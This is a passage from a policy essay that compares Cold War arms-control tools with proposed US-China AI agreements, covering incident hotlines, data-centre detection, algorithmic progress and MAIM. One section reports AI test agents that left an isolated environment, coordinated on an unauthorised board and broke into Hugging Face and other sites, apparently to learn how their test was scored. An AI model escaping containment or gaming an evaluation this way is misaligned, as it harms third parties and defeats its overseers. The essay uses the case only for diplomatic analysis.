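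The term "super intelligence" matters a little, because as researchers use it, it would exclude every incident so far. A bigger problem is that "incident" is unclear. Berkowitz (2026) noted in the *Axios* article *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which events would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. An investor quoted in *The Straits Times* article *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether the term covered a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash, and who would be at each end of the line.

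The two governments have said more about who runs the wider AI dialogue. China's commerce ministry places it under the existing trade consultations, led by Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. The two sides agreed on the incident channel in the same round of trade talks. Trade officials may be easier to reach than generals, given the events of 2001 and 2023. But if the channel is also part of the trade talks, a dispute over tariffs or chips could close it. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that Washington tightened its chip controls again on 16 November, days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

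The two militaries have separately promised to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". Neither government has said which channel it would use if an AI agent got into a military network.

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent described the AI channel as a direct way for the two countries to alert each other to serious incidents, and said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He added that Americans should "harbor no illusions" about the two countries' differences. He had earlier suggested that later talks might cover how to respond to uncontrollable AI agents and to the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for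 global governance*. His November speech did not make clear whether the channel was working yet, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026).

### The Hugging Face break-in as a test case

The break-in at Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and data for developers worldwide, shows what a first message on the AI incident channel would involve. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its agents' cyber skills in an environment that was meant to be isolated. The evaluation organisation METR reported that August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

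Because the victim was American, Washington did not need to contact Beijing. Suppose instead that the agents had broken into a Chinese company on the same dates and the investigations had moved at the same speed.

| Date in 2026 | What people knew | What Washington could have told Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | OpenAI had not yet recognised the attack as its agents' work | Nothing |
| 16 July | The victim had disclosed the break-in | That American officials would look into it |
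| 20 July | OpenAI had found that its agents were likely responsible, and was moving to contain them | That an American company's test had probably gone wrong, and what the company was doing about it |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators had published detailed reports | How many agents took part, how they behaved and what probably motivated them |

On this timetable, the first message would be a question from Beijing. For four days, Washington could honestly have answered only that it didn't know. An early denial, made in good faith because no American agency was involved, would have done lasting damage once OpenAI discovered the truth.

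By 20 July Washington could have sent a message more like Johnson's about the *Liberty*, which described American actions without waiting for a full explanation. It would have to identify the systems known to be affected, say that an American company's agents were probably responsible and that no government agency had ordered the intrusion, and explain what the company had shut down. It would also have to give Chinese defenders enough technical detail to recognise any agents still active. The message should admit what was still unknown, including whether the agents had copied anything or left anything behind, and promise a time for the next report. Finally, it would ask Beijing not to retaliate while the two sides compared records.

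The government would run the channel, but OpenAI would have most of these facts. In 1967 Johnson could ask his own navy what its planes were doing, but Bessent would have to rely on a company with lawyers, investors and possible criminal liability to consider. California's frontier AI law, which took effect in January 2026, gives developers up to 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state unless someone is in imminent danger. That is far too slow for a diplomatic crisis. A useful channel would need a rule requiring companies to tell a named federal office within hours of suspecting that their systems have crossed a border, even if the suspicion later proves wrong.

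### Why Beijing might not believe it

Beijing might doubt an American explanation that AI agents had acted on their own, because a government caught spying would say the same thing. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, thinks an AI hotline could be a step in the right direction, but says it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. Hundreds of agents working together could easily look like a planned operation, and Chinese officials might find it hard to believe that the agents only wanted to understand how a test was scored. Those officials also know that the American military buys AI from the companies that develop these agents.

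The United States received such an explanation in 2023, when China insisted that its balloon was a civilian airship blown off course. The United States called it a spy balloon and shot it down. American officials later said that it had not collected intelligence while crossing the country, and that wind might have pushed it off its intended path. Part of China's account may therefore have been true, but China gave it only after Americans had spotted the balloon.

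Timing makes a large difference to how much an explanation is worth. Suppose Beijing puts the probability that an intrusion was an accident at 0.4. Like a friendly speech, a claim of accident made only after Beijing has found the intrusion leaves that figure unchanged, because honest and dishonest governments would both make it. Now suppose Washington reports an intrusion that Beijing had not yet discovered. An honest government might do this with probability 0.6 and a spying one with probability 0.05, since it would be giving away its own operation. The probability of an accident then rises to

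(0.4 × 0.6) / (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.05) ≈ 0.89

These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why quick detection inside AI companies matters for diplomacy. In the Hugging Face case, the victim disclosed the break-in four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents, so the more convincing kind of message was not possible.

Records could support a late explanation. Chinese investigators could compare a list of affected systems with their own logs. The agents' written reasoning would be better evidence of what they were trying to do, but an American company could have edited it, and handing over all of it might reveal how the company builds and tests its models. METR's investigation would help somewhat, but METR is American, and Beijing might want an investigator it had helped to choose.

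### What the naval rules could add

The Incidents at Sea Agreement is only a partial model for such cases, because it restrained captains who could obey an order to stop, whereas the agents in July did not stay within their limits. Similar rules for AI would have to bind the people who run the tests, for example by requiring them to keep agents with strong cyber skills physically disconnected from the internet. It might also help if agents identified their operator whenever they connected to an outside system, much like the naval signals. This would make honest errors easier to trace, although spies would leave the identification off and a runaway agent might remove it.

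The annual review may be easier to copy. American and Chinese specialists could begin with published cases, such as OpenAI's acknowledgement that its agents also hacked into other websites, including an Australian government data portal. They could agree on which cases should have triggered a message and practise sending it. Regular meetings would also give each side people to call. The meetings would not ensure that Beijing answered during a crisis over Taiwan, and Chinese officials could still refuse to take part to punish Washington for something else. Routine messages, like the hourly tests on the hotline, would at least show each government whether the other was still monitoring the channel.

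## The 1972 missile limits and what can be seen of AI from outside

On 26 May 1972, at a summit in Moscow, Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the first limits on long-range nuclear missiles. Two and a half years of Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) had produced an Interim Agreement on offensive missiles and an Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty on defences against them. Each government would use its own satellites, radars and other sensors, which diplomats called "national technical means", to check the other's compliance. Neither agreement provided for inspectors to enter either country.

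### The freeze on launchers

The Interim Agreement was to last five years while the two sides negotiated a more complete agreement. It limited the number of launchers, meaning silos on land and missile tubes on submarines, but not the number of missiles or warheads. After 1 July 1972, neither country could start building new silos, but both could finish those under construction. Either could add submarine tubes, up to a ceiling, if it dismantled an equal number of older launchers.

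| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based launchers at signing | 1,054 | about 1,618 |
| Submarine tubes at signing | 656 | 740 |
| Most submarine tubes allowed | 710 | 950 |
| Most modern missile submarines allowed | 44 | 62 |

The agreement gives no figures for silos. Those in the table come from an official American commentary, which the Aerospace Corporation (2021) reproduces with the text of the *Interim Agreement*. The Soviet figure was an American estimate, and *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016) puts it at 1,607. The difference of 11 silos hardly mattered, because the agreement banned digging new ones and satellites could photograph any digging.

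Many Americans resented the higher Soviet ceilings. But the United States had more bombers, which the agreement did not cover, and its missiles carried more warheads. In June 1972 Kissinger's deputy assured Ronald Reagan, then governor of California, that the United States was ahead by about 5,900 warheads to 3,700.

The negotiators did less well with weapons that were harder to classify or track. They agreed that neither side could convert silos for light missiles into silos for heavy ones, but the Soviet delegation would not define "heavy", so the Americans read out their own definition. The United States also wanted to ban missiles on mobile launchers because they would be hard to verify. When the Soviets refused, it settled for declaring that such missiles would be inconsistent with the agreement's aims.

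### Why the treaty restricted defences

The ABM Treaty allowed each country two defended sites, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with at most 100 interceptors at each. The sites had to be at least 1,300 kilometres apart to keep them from growing into a national defence. New early-warning radars had to be on a country's borders and face outward, since a big radar in the interior could guide interceptors. The treaty also banned defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on vehicles. In 1974 the two governments cut the allowance to one site each. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

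Forbidding countries to defend themselves against missiles can make a surprise attack less tempting. Suppose a country has 1,000 warheads and a surprise attack destroys 900 of them. The other 100 would still devastate an undefended attacker, so the attack makes no sense. But an attacker with several hundred good interceptors might hope to stop most of those 100, and in a crisis it might be tempted to strike first.

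Defences can also speed up an arms race in peacetime. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017) explains that a country facing a missile defence has a reason to build enough missiles to overwhelm it. This had already begun by 1972, when Soviet interceptors around Moscow had, according to Kieninger, helped set off the American programme to put several warheads on one missile. Each government gave the other less reason to build more missiles by leaving its own cities exposed.

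### Satellites and the commission

In both 1972 agreements, each side promised to use its national technical means lawfully, not to interfere with the other's, and not to deliberately hide things from them. The Soviet Union, which had shot down an American spy plane twelve years earlier, thus agreed to leave American spy satellites alone.

The rule against hiding had an exception for existing construction practices, so a shipyard that already worked under a roof could keep doing so. The American delegation worried about this and stated that it attached particular importance to the rule where crews fitted out or berthed submarines. The procedures for replacing old launchers also relied on visible events, since a country had to start dismantling the old launchers when the replacement submarine began its sea trials.

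Some satellite pictures are ambiguous, so the ABM Treaty created a Standing Consultative Commission, in which American and Soviet officials met privately to discuss suspicious activity, volunteer information and agree on dismantling procedures. In 1973 the United States noticed a new type of silo being built at Soviet missile bases. Soviet officials replied that the silos were for launch control and would hold no missiles, and American intelligence eventually agreed. The Soviets complained in turn about shelters that American crews put over silos while working on them, and the United States made the shelters smaller.

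An official commentary that the Federation of American Scientists reproduces with the text of the ABM Treaty claims that the Soviet Union either stopped or satisfactorily explained every activity the Americans complained about. The government that negotiated the treaty had an interest in seeing it that way, and the commission had less success in the 1980s. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* still lists the launch-control silos among alleged Soviet violations. Even so, the silo case went about as well as such a dispute can. The Americans could raise their question in the commission and then check the answer for themselves.

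### The weapon the agreement left out

A count of silos doesn't show how many warheads are inside them. In August 1968 the United States began testing multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles, or MIRVs, which let one missile send several warheads to different targets.

A declassified American paper in the National Security Archive concluded that a ban on deploying MIRVs would probably require inspectors to examine missiles at random, which was almost certainly not negotiable. But each side could track the other's flight tests from outside, so a ban on testing could have worked without inspectors if it had come before the tests succeeded. The United States had flown seven tests by June 1969 and planned 21 more over the following year.

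Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, wanted to stop MIRVs and missile defences together, but Nixon would not let him propose it. Smith warned in 1969 that an agreement that left some weapons unrestricted would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels". In 1970 the United States offered a MIRV ban but required on-site inspection, a condition Kieninger believes Nixon and Kissinger included to make Moscow refuse.

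The offer was also flawed because it would have stopped Soviet testing while leaving the United States with a weapon it had already tested. A member of the American delegation told the broadcaster WGBH that the negotiators had asked to add a ban on production, and that Washington had said no. Senior Soviet officials later told him they thought their government would have accepted a test ban anyway.

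Kissinger gave a different account in Time's *A New Approach to Arms Control*. He wrote that the Soviets had ignored American hints about a ban, that MIRVs were the only funded programme that could answer the Soviet build-up, and that he had doubted Soviet missiles would soon be accurate enough to threaten American ones. Michael Krepon, co-founder of the Stimson Center think tank, is unconvinced, and argues in Arms Control Wonk's *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (2016) that hard-liners in both capitals wanted MIRVs and that verification was never the real obstacle.

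The freeze on missile silos held, but the number of warheads grew. According to estimates in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Rise and Semi-Fall of MIRV*, each side had about 2,200 warheads on land-based missiles in 1975. By 1980 the Soviet Union had 5,630 on roughly 1,400 missiles, while the American number had not changed. Each Soviet SS-18 carried ten warheads, so 308 of these missiles were enough to aim two warheads at every American silo, with many to spare. Because one missile could now destroy several, whoever fired first again had an advantage.

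American fears of such an attack helped justify the arms build-up of the late 1970s and early 1980s. Podvig (2008) argues in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* that the danger was illusory because Soviet missiles were less accurate than American analysts had assumed. Kissinger said in 1974 that he wished he had thought more carefully about "the implications of a MIRVed world". Krepon replies that everyone involved knew perfectly well what would happen.

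The launcher freeze still had some value. The Soviet Union was producing 200 to 300 new missiles a year during the talks, and without the freeze it might have put MIRVs into many more silos.

### What outsiders can see of a data centre

A large AI data centre, like a missile silo, takes a long time to build and then stays in one place. It also uses a lot of electricity and releases nearly all of it as heat. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) work out how small a data centre has to be before outsiders can no longer detect it.

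A data centre with the computing power of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts day and night and needs rows of cooling towers or large chillers. The building might cover only 2,000 square metres, and very few buildings of that size have cooling towers. A program that the researcher Joshua Clymer wrote to recognise data centres in satellite images found every one above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four below it. This is only one study, and intelligence agencies may do better. But at 1,000 H100s, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container.

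Electricity use is a weaker clue. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate, with 70% confidence, of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide. The researchers who made it think they probably missed some, including Chinese ones. Cryptocurrency mines and some factories draw power as steadily as data centres do. A foreign government would also need the power company's records.

Trade and sales data help to show how many chips are unaccounted for. Epoch AI has traced the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, but the data centres it has located hold only 15% of the total. Of the 4.5 million chips without a named owner, it attributes 1.12 million to China. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further research could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million. This puts a rough, though high, upper bound on the size of the largest secret data centre.

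Whether a hidden data centre matters depends on what an agreement forbids. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about two years' work for 16 H100s, while two other proposals put the ceiling at 10²⁷. If larger groups of chips were equally efficient, the times would be:

| H100s at the site | View from outside | Time to 10²⁴ | Time to 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
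| 100 | Fits in a shipping container | 4 months | 320 years |
| 1,000 | Cooling like a hospital's | 12 days | 32 years |
| 10,000 | Usually recognisable, unless someone hides it | 1 day | 3 years |
| 100,000 | Difficult to hide, but not impossible | 3 hours | 4 months |

Satellites would be the main way to check the higher ceiling but would help little with the lower one. Koopmanschap and Barten don't think anyone could rule out a hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, so even the higher ceiling would be vulnerable to deliberate concealment. A developer might also spread one training run over many small sites. For this reason, Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips from the few factories that make them to searching for secret buildings.

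A Soviet missile silo had a single purpose, so American officials could learn most of what they needed to know about the silos by counting them. But observers cannot tell from outside whether AI chips are training a model or running one, and finding out would require checks inside the data center.

The rules of 1972 could still be useful. The United States and China could promise not to disguise cooling equipment or blind each other's satellites, and could set up a commission to discuss unusual buildings. If Chinese officials asked about an unexplained site next to a Texas power station, the Americans could answer that it was a bitcoin mine and offer its electricity records. Each government would learn a little about the other's industry, but much less than from an inspection. American officials might gain more than Chinese ones, because American companies already reveal a lot about their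 data centres in permits and reports to investors.

Baker (2023) points out in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that all the strongest nuclear inspection systems grew out of weaker ones. An agreement letting the United States and China observe each other's AI work from outside might therefore be worth having even if it missed a lot.

### Algorithmic progress

A cap on chips or training runs would have a gap like the one that MIRVs went through, because better algorithms let the same chips do more every year. If a stock of chips becomes g times as effective each year, its effective compute doubles every

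12 × ln 2 / ln g months.

If algorithms improve threefold a year, the effectiveness of the same chips doubles in about 7.6 months, or in about 4.6 months if they improve sixfold. Soviet warheads on land-based missiles multiplied by about 2.6 between 1975 and 1980. Algorithms improving threefold a year would match that increase in ten months, and over five years, the term of the 1972 Interim Agreement, they would make the same chips 243 times as effective.

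Satellites would also become less useful for detecting violations as AI models came to need fewer chips. If efficiency triples each year, a model that needs 10,000 H100s today would need only 1,000 in about two years. If it grows sixfold each year, that would take about 15 months. The chips would then fit in a building that satellites usually can't recognise, though they can usually recognise one large enough for 10,000.

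Nobody knows the true rate of algorithmic progress in AI. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months. Their 95% range was five to 14 months, which equals a yearly efficiency gain of roughly 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates from threefold to 60-fold. The estimates differ partly because researchers measure different abilities. Some improvements also help only very large models, so a rate measured at the frontier may not apply to a smuggler with a few hundred chips.

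A cap might slow this progress. Researchers test new methods by training models, and a method that works in a small experiment often fails in a large one. If losing large experiments cut the rate of progress from threefold a year to 1.5-fold, doubling would take about 20 months, and the gain over five years would be less than eightfold. How far the rate would fall depends on whether researchers are mainly short of chips or of ideas, which is disputed. Researchers could still run many small experiments under the cap, and a government trying to get around it would fund that work.

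Barnett doubts that a cap would hold for more than a few months without some restrictions on research. He suggests that governments could keep track of the fairly small number of people able to advance the frontier and interview them about their work. That would be intrusive, and it would be much less useful once AI systems could do the research themselves.

MIRVs were easier to stop than new AI training methods in one respect, because they had to be flight-tested before anyone would rely on them and the other side could watch the tests. Training methods have no equivalent test. The closest thing is probably the large training run that shows a method works. This is another reason to limit such runs early, since no treaty can undo the knowledge once a method is known.

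### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The ABM Treaty deliberately kept both countries vulnerable. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a similar vulnerability could stabilise competition over AI. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI.

Suppose China learns that an American project is close to superintelligence. Its leaders would expect the United States either to dominate them or to lose control of the system, and both are reasons to stop the project. They could begin by spying on it, then secretly corrupt its training runs, then openly attack its power supply, and finally bomb the data centre. The United States could do the same to a Chinese project, so neither country would gain by trying to dominate the other. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the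 superpowers are already in this situation, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. To keep the situation stable, they want governments to tell each other what would provoke an attack, and to build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, object to comparing MAIM with nuclear deterrence, which threatened retaliation *after* an attack, because MAIM requires a state to attack before its rival has done anything to it. A Cold War government could wait because its submarines would survive an attack, but a state that waits under MAIM may lose permanently.

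A government that suspects a rival is close therefore has a reason to strike early and on poor evidence. The ABM Treaty was meant to remove this kind of pressure.

The evidence would often be poor. Satellites can find a large data centre, but they can't show how close its owner is to superintelligence, and the decisive step might be a better algorithm that doesn't change how the building looks. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, who study AI policy, also doubt that sabotage would stop a determined state for long, since the state could restore a copy of its model and continue elsewhere. David Abecassis, who helped draft the Scher treaty, thinks MAIM lacks clear lines that a state could see its rival cross. He would draw them earlier and around things that outsiders can check.

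Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered the critics in an article later in 2025. They propose drawing the line at AI systems that carry out AI research without people, because that could lead quickly to superintelligence. They expect spies to detect such a project even if satellites miss it, since AI companies are poorly protected and many employees would know about it. They also argue that deterrence has never needed perfect information, and that states will think about sabotage whether or not anyone gives it a name.

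The last point is hard to deny, but it shows only that both sides are vulnerable. In 1972 vulnerability alone was not enough to make the rivalry stable, and the two governments had to agree to leave themselves undefended. The equivalent for AI would be to agree not to bury data centres, scatter them or protect them too well. Many people who worry about AI want stronger protection, because thieves can steal a dangerous model from a poorly protected company. Each improvement in the company's security would also make MAIM's threat less believable.

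## The INF Treaty and the first inspectors on site

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty was the first agreement to let the United States and the Soviet Union inspect each other's nuclear missile sites. The agreements of 1972 had kept inspectors out of both countries, which suited Soviet leaders, who had treated inspection as a cover for espionage since the 1940s. In July 1988, under the INF Treaty, a team of Americans moved in beside a missile factory in a closed Soviet city and began checking what left the factory.

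### How the Soviet position changed

Soviet refusals of on-site inspection had never been quite absolute. In test ban talks in the late 1970s, Soviet negotiators accepted inspections in principle, as long as the host country could refuse them. Gorbachev went further in January 1986, when he proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by 2000 and offered on-site inspection as one way to check the reductions.

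Many American officials took this for propaganda, but a private group tested it. On 28 May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental organisation, signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences. As Amramina and Pilipenko recount in a Russian history of the project, the agreement allowed three American seismic stations near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, the main Soviet nuclear test site. Soviet scientists were to set up stations near the American site in Nevada. By August, American and Soviet scientists were running the Semipalatinsk stations together.

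Gorbachev's moratorium on nuclear testing was still in force that summer. Thomas Cochran, who led the American team, told the Los Angeles Times (1986) that Moscow had not decided whether the Americans could record any later tests. He suspected that Soviet officials didn't want precise measurements of their explosions. When testing resumed in February 1987, the Americans had to switch their instruments off for each test.

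The project was therefore a weak check on Soviet behaviour. But the scientists could still learn how seismic waves travelled through the local rock, which helps in judging the size of an explosion from far away. In September 1987 they set off three large chemical explosions for this purpose. Yevgeny Velikhov, the physicist who represented the Soviet Academy, also had a political aim. He told reporters that the project would show that a complete test ban could be verified, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Soviets to monitor U.S. nuclear tests on site*.

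The first binding commitment came in Stockholm, where 35 states were negotiating rules to make a surprise attack in Europe less likely. On 29 August 1986 Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the Soviet General Staff, came to the conference to announce that the Soviet Union would accept inspections. Under the Stockholm Document, which the states adopted in September, governments had to give 42 days' notice of large military exercises. A suspicious government could send four officers to inspect an exercise, and no host, including the Soviet Union, had the right to refuse. Harahan (1993), in *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, counts only five such inspections in 1987, one of them American. The inspectors watched troops on manoeuvres, which was much less intrusive than looking inside a missile canister.

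### What the INF Treaty required

Gorbachev and Reagan signed the INF Treaty in December 1987. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The main Soviet one was the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach targets throughout Europe. The United States had responded to it with cruise missiles and the Pershing II, which could hit Soviet targets from West Germany within minutes. According to Richter's *Implementing the INF-Treaty*, the Soviet Union also kept 162 SS-20s east of the Urals to threaten China. The ban was worldwide, so it removed those too, though China gave up nothing in return.

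During the talks the Americans had demanded the right to inspect almost any suspicious place at short notice. They backed away when it seemed Soviet negotiators might agree, because American intelligence agencies and defence companies did not want Soviet officers at their own sites. The final treaty confined inspections to an agreed list of places, so each side would have to use satellites and spies to look for missiles anywhere else. The American reversal is an example of the transparency-security trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe.

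Verification began with an exchange of data. Each government declared the number, location, size and weight of its missiles, launchers and support equipment, and sent updates every six months through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres. It also had to give 30 days' notice before destroying missiles. When it moved a missile between sites, it had to report the move within 48 hours of the missile's arrival.

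For 60 days from 1 July 1988, American teams toured the Soviet sites and Soviet teams toured the American ones, comparing what they found with the declarations. Together they recorded 7,681 missiles and other listed items. One team from each country also measured a randomly chosen missile of each type, and that country used the measurements as the standard for all its later inspections.

After that came visits to watch the missiles being destroyed, visits to confirm that closed bases were really closed, and short-notice visits to any site on the list apart from former missile factories. The On-Site Inspection Agency's *INF Treaty On-Site Inspections* (1994), a status report from the American body that carried out the work, gives the totals up to June 1994:

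| Type of inspection | What it checked | By the United States | By the Soviet Union and its successors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The declared numbers and locations | 117 | 34 |
| Elimination | The destruction of missiles and launchers | 137 | 109 |
| Closeout | That a closed site had no missiles left | 100 | 27 |
| Short-notice | Any listed site, active or closed | 105 | 105 |

The Americans made more visits because they had more to see. The Soviet Union had declared about 130 sites and the United States 31.

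For a short-notice inspection, a team of up to ten flew to an agreed airport and only then named the site. The hosts had nine hours to take the team there, and the team had 24 hours to inspect it. Each side could make 20 visits a year at first, then 15, then ten, for a total of 185 over 13 years. If the Americans had chosen at random, a given Soviet site would have had about a 15% chance of a visit in each of the first three years. The United States had fewer sites, so the same quota let Soviet inspectors reach nearly two-thirds of them in a year. The equal quotas therefore favoured the Soviet side, though a Soviet commander hiding a missile would still have taken a considerable risk.

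By May 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Their crews burned, exploded, crushed, cut up or fired off the missiles while the other side's inspectors watched. Because Gorbachev had accepted much larger cuts than Reagan, the order of steps was delicate. Richter explains that the two governments aimed for equal results instead of equal reductions. After 29 months, for instance, neither could deploy intermediate-range missiles carrying more than 180 warheads. Unlike Baruch's plan, the INF schedule left neither side exposed partway through.

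The warheads survived because crews removed them before destroying the missiles, and the treaty had no rules for counting or dismantling them. Many of the hardest questions about secrecy therefore never came up.

The last INF inspections took place in 2001. By then the United States had carried out 540 and the other parties 311, according to a 2001 American speech published by International Information Programs. These figures appear to exclude the permanent monitoring at factory gates.

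### Telling a banned missile from a permitted one

The Votkinsk factory, about 1,000 kilometres from Moscow, had assembled the banned SS-20 and continued to assemble the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. The two missiles had similar first stages and travelled in similar canisters and rail cars, so an SS-20 could have left the factory looking like an SS-25.

The treaty let up to 30 Americans live outside the factory gates and watch them day and night for up to 13 years, without entering the factory. The Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections* explains that inspectors could tell the missiles apart by the length of the second stage, which was 2.87 metres in the banned SS-20 and 3.07 metres in the SS-25. They could weigh and measure any rail car big enough to hold a banned missile, then use an X-ray machine to find the length and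 diameter of the second stage inside. Eight times a year they could also have a canister opened and look in, and the Soviets could not know in advance which canisters they would pick.

Soviet inspectors had the same kind of post at Magna, Utah, outside a factory that had made rocket motors for the Pershing II. They were there mainly for reciprocity, since the United States had no similar missile still in production and the Soviets had less to worry about.

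SS-20s could also be hidden at the SS-20 bases that the Soviet army was converting to SS-25s, because the missiles stayed in their canisters on the launch vehicles. Inspectors told the two missiles apart by the number of warheads, which was three on an SS-20 and one on an SS-25. Warheads give off neutrons that a detector outside the canister can pick up.

In the summer of 1989 an American team took reference readings at one base of each kind, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* describes. If a later reading was within 50% of the reference, the inspectors accepted the missile as permitted. Otherwise, the hosts had to open the canister. Three warheads should emit very roughly three times as many neutrons as one similar warhead, so even a 50% margin could distinguish the two missiles. At the end of the visit the inspectors also chose one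 canister at random to be opened, regardless of its reading. *Radiation detection in treaty verification*, from Sandia National Laboratories, notes that the neutron readings were the treaty's only check on the nuclear parts of the weapons.

None of these methods required the Soviet Union to explain how its missiles or warheads worked. The inspectors only needed to answer narrow questions, such as whether a stage was 20 centimetres too short, and the negotiators chose instruments that would reveal little else. Most inspection teams carried little more than tape measures, scales, torches and Polaroid cameras. If an inspector saw something that didn't match the declarations, the hosts photographed it with the inspectors' camera, and each side kept a copy. Governments could then raise the matter in a Special Verification Commission in Geneva.

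These methods depended on physical differences that both sides had already measured. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* points out that nobody has comparable measurements for AI systems yet.

### The X-ray dispute of 1990

CargoScan, the X-ray machine at Votkinsk, was the only part of the verification system that was badly late. According to The Moscow Times (2015), opponents of the treaty in Washington, including Senator Jesse Helms, cited the delay as proof that nobody could verify peace.

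American engineers declared the machine ready in January 1990. In late February Soviet officials raised objections about radiation safety, operating procedures and the storage of images on magnetic tape. The storage of images was probably the most sensitive issue, since experts in Washington could study a stored picture of the SS-25 at leisure. On 1 March a rail car carrying a missile left the factory. The Americans asked to scan it, and the Soviets refused because they had not yet agreed that the machine was ready. The two sides put the car in a shelter inside the American compound, where inspectors watched it constantly while the two governments argued.

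On 9 March the factory's managers took the car away without a scan and said more would follow. The American commander protested, had the car photographed and asked the Soviets to open the canister, which they did. Two more cars left the same day after only a manual inspection. The US Secretary of State complained to the Soviet foreign minister, and experts from both countries spent five days at Votkinsk working out new procedures. By the end of March the machine was scanning Soviet rail cars.

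Harahan, the inspection agency's own historian, calls the Soviet action "extremely serious". It violated the treaty as the Americans understood it, but it probably did not hide any missiles. The inspectors looked inside the first canister and measured the other two cars by hand. The dispute was manageable partly because they had several ways to check the same thing, so they could still check it when they lost one method for a few weeks. Soviet officials also allowed the canister to be opened during the dispute, which they would have had little reason to do if they were cheating.

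### The Joint Verification Experiment and START

While the first INF inspectors were at work, scientists from the two governments were measuring each other's nuclear explosions. A 1974 treaty capped underground tests at 150 kilotons, but the US Senate had never approved it, and the Reagan administration suspected that some Soviet tests had exceeded the limit. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, Soviet scientists measured an American test in Nevada in August, and American scientists measured a Soviet test at Semipalatinsk in September.

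The American government preferred to measure explosions with a cable in a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and the speed at which the cable shortens shows how powerful the explosion was. This method is accurate, but it puts foreign equipment very close to a nuclear weapon as it explodes, so the rules that followed in 1990 let the testing country block signals that might reveal the weapon's design. Seismometers also recorded both explosions, which helped scientists interpret readings from a distance. The 1974 treaty finally took effect in December 1990.

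The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of July 1991 extended inspection to long-range missiles and bombers, each side's most important weapons. START permitted many of these weapons, so inspectors had to count what remained, including the warheads on individual missiles, and they could see the warheads only under covers. According to an On-Site Inspection Agency briefing, the first round of visits covered 38 sites in the United States and 65 in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. When INF inspections ended, the Americans at Votkinsk stayed on under START. The Arms Control Association reports that Russia chose not to keep a similar post in the United States.

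The INF experience influenced START. American and Soviet negotiators followed the inspections closely, and in August 1988 the deputy head of the Soviet inspection agency told journalists that the same methods could work for long-range weapons. This fits the pattern Baker found, in which strong inspection systems develop from weaker ones.

He also finds that the strongest system of each kind (for missile limits, for test bans and for keeping the bomb from spreading) had no known major failures and detected the few known serious attempts at cheating. The weaker, earlier systems did fail. The worst case was the International Atomic Energy Agency's older safeguards, which concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq came close to building a bomb while inspectors were visiting, and governments tightened the rules as a result.

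This record is encouraging, but it can include only violations that someone discovered. Also, a government that plans to cheat will usually refuse strict inspections, so strict systems may look good partly because the countries that accepted them meant to comply. The INF Treaty fits both explanations, since its inspections were thorough and Gorbachev wanted to get rid of the missiles.

### Whether inspection built trust

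In June 1989 the Americans at Votkinsk held an open house for more than 200 guests. The American ambassador, Jack Matlock, told them that conscientiously fulfilling one treaty "breeds trust" that helps with other disputes. Many participants felt the same. But the Soviet Union had accepted inspection before any INF inspector arrived, so the inspections can't explain that change of policy.

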